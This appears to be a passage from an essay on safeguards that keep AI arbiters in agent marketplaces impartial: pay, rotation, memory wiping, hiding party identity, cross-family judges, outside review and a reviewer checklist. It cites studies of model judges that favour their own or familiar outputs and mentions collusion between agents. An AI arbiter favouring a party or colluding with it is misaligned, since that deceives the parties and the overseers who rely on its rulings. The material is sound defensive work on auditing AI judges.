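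The best evidence comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, the researchers moved 233 to a different system. According to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, the researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of the reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

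Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of pay or rechecking. A marketplace that adopted only random assignment might benefit much less. Random assignment also achieves little if all the arbiters run on the same model, or if the marketplace decides which arbiters go into the pool. It also makes less use of expertise, because an arbiter that is good at judging logo disputes may be assigned one about server time.

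Paying the arbiter the same fee whoever wins helps, but the hope of future work can still influence it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this point about the auditors of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and note that other fields typically consider an auditor's independence at risk once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An arbitration company that received most of its cases from one marketplace would be far above that level.

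Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none of them because evidence on these alternatives is limited. They expect insurers to want accurate risk assessments, but an insurer may have a stake in a dispute. If it covers sellers' losses, it saves money each time an arbiter rules for a seller. A levy on both buyers and sellers avoids this conflict of interest, although whoever manages the fund could still reward friendly arbiters.

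### Rotation and clearing the memory

Rotation limits how long an arbiter and a party deal with each other. US law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to change at least every five years, but the evidence that this improves audits is weak. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported on two US studies that found no significant decline in quality during partners' five-year terms and little or no benefit from a new partner's fresh look. One found some signs that quality fell after a change, perhaps because the new partner knew less about the client.

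Changing the whole firm may make more difference. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined the areas that European auditors identified as most important in their reports. A new firm brought a fresh look, while a new partner within the same firm seemed to have less influence. But a different list of concerns is not necessarily better, and changing firms is expensive. Lennox, in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, quotes a 2003 US government study that concluded mandatory firm changes might not be the most efficient way to protect independence, given the costs and the lost knowledge. Federsel still called the evidence inconclusive, although Florio's *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* covered 128 studies published up to 2022.

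Replacing a model arbiter with another copy that inherits its notes is not really rotation. Switching to a different developer's model is closer to changing the audit firm. If arbiters rotate on a fixed timetable, a party that expects a more favorable arbiter next month can wait to file its claim.

Clearing the arbiter's memory between cases gives many of the benefits of rotation with almost no effort, because it removes any opinions of the parties that the arbiter has written into its notes. Nobody has tested how much this reduces bias in arbiters, but the experiments on collusion suggest that a partial wipe can leave the old behaviour in place. A full wipe loses useful knowledge and makes it harder to notice when a party repeats a false claim, so a separate monitor should look for repeated claims.

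An arbiter can also learn about past cases in other ways. Its developer may have trained it on its past rulings, or an agent's designer may paste a list of the agent's earlier victories into its statement. The platform would have to check the training data and remove such lists.

### Hiding who the parties are

An arbiter can't favour a party it doesn't recognise. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had agents debate exam questions, with each agent seeing its own previous answer and another agent's. When the two answers differed, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, was about 61 percentage points more likely to adopt the other agent's answer than to keep its own. Removing the labels that showed whose answer was whose reduced the gap to about 2 points. The agents in this experiment were peers, but removing labels would also suit an arbiter that has to reconsider its own ruling.

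A file with no names in it often still identifies the parties. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a test of agents that trade in simulated markets, the judge's files contained run identifiers that named the model and the test condition. The paper acknowledges this and reports a human check of 200 judgements, but not a second round with the identifiers removed. A party's choices can also identify it. In the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple program correctly named the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although the models had written none of the text.

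Disguising a party's style is harder still. Mahbub and Feng studied cases in which a judge had to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's correct one. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer or choose it. To remove the remaining clues, they had the judge rewrite the other model's answer in the judge's own style, but the judge then chose its own wrong answer more often. With no difference in style left, it probably chose the answer it agreed with.

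Some of this preference may not have been favouritism. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to this experiment, the preference fell from 35.3 points to 6.5 for Llama 4 Scout and to zero for two smaller models. If a judge cannot tell which answer is right, a disguise will not correct that.

Rewriting the parties' statements can also change what they mean. "Delivery by Friday" might become "delivery on Friday", so each party should approve its own rewritten statement before the arbiter sees it.

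Another approach is to have a model fill in a form with the relevant facts and let code decide from the form, which has no space for a name or a reputation. Basu and Chakraborty tried this with nine models. For seven of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the share of decisions that irrelevant details could change. Gemini's share fell from 5.3% to 0.2%. But GPT-5.2's share rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the form inconsistently. The method also needs a rule for every case, so it would not help much with a vague brief.

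### Choosing a model from another family

An arbiter from a different model family than the parties should be less likely to favor familiar wording. But the most accurate available model may share a family with one of the parties, and on a large marketplace there may be no family that is neutral in every dispute. The platform would then need several arbiters and would have to exclude from each dispute any that shared a family with either side. Even this can fail, because developers may have trained a party's model on the arbiter's answers without disclosing it.

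An unrelated judge may also be wrong for other reasons. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) tested judges ranging from the same model they were judging to an independent one. The judges had to decide whether rewriting a text had moved it into a different category, for example by turning a positive review negative. Even the best choice of judge differed from human assessments by an average of 22.78%. A platform should therefore compare possible arbiters on planted disputes instead of choosing whichever is least related to the parties.

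### Outside review

The other safeguards depend on someone checking that they work. In Gujarat, independent agencies rechecked a random selection of audits, so an auditor could not know which reports were safe to falsify. A reviewer of arbiters could similarly select past disputes at random, run its own replays and plant its own test cases.

Brundage and colleagues describe what independence would require of a reviewer of AI companies, and most of it applies to arbiters. The reviewer should choose its own methods and measures rather than confirm tests the company has selected. It should disclose its financial ties, and staff should wait before moving between the reviewer and a company it reviews. The company may correct factual mistakes in a draft, but the reviewer should record what the company asked to change. Another body should check the reviewers.

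Reviews also go out of date, because an arbiter that passed a replay test in March may be running on a new model by June. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an approval state the model version and settings it covers, and that it lapse or go back for review after an important change.

The review takes experts' time and requires access to files that the parties may want to keep private. It fails if the marketplace picks and pays the reviewer, because that recreates the problem the review was meant to solve. It can also fail less obviously if the marketplace limits the reviewer to one kind of dispute and publishes the result as if it covered them all.

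### A reviewer's checklist

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who prepared the planted disputes? | The arbiter's operator did, or a copy of the model can pick them out |
| Does the platform report missed cases, needless interventions, wrong rulings and non-rulings separately? | It has one accuracy score |
| What changes when names, order and style are exchanged? | Changed rulings lean towards one party |
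| How did the tester choose the disputes to replay? | The sample leaves out disputes that the familiar agent lost |
| Do parties win more as contact grows? | They do, but not before a copy without notes |
| Who assigns and pays the arbiter? | A party or the marketplace does, or one client provides more than 10–15% of its income |
| What can the arbiter see? | Names, file identifiers, past wins or the party's fate |
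| Which version did the tests cover? | The model, prompt or notes have changed since |
| Who chose the reviewer? | The marketplace did, and it also set the scope |
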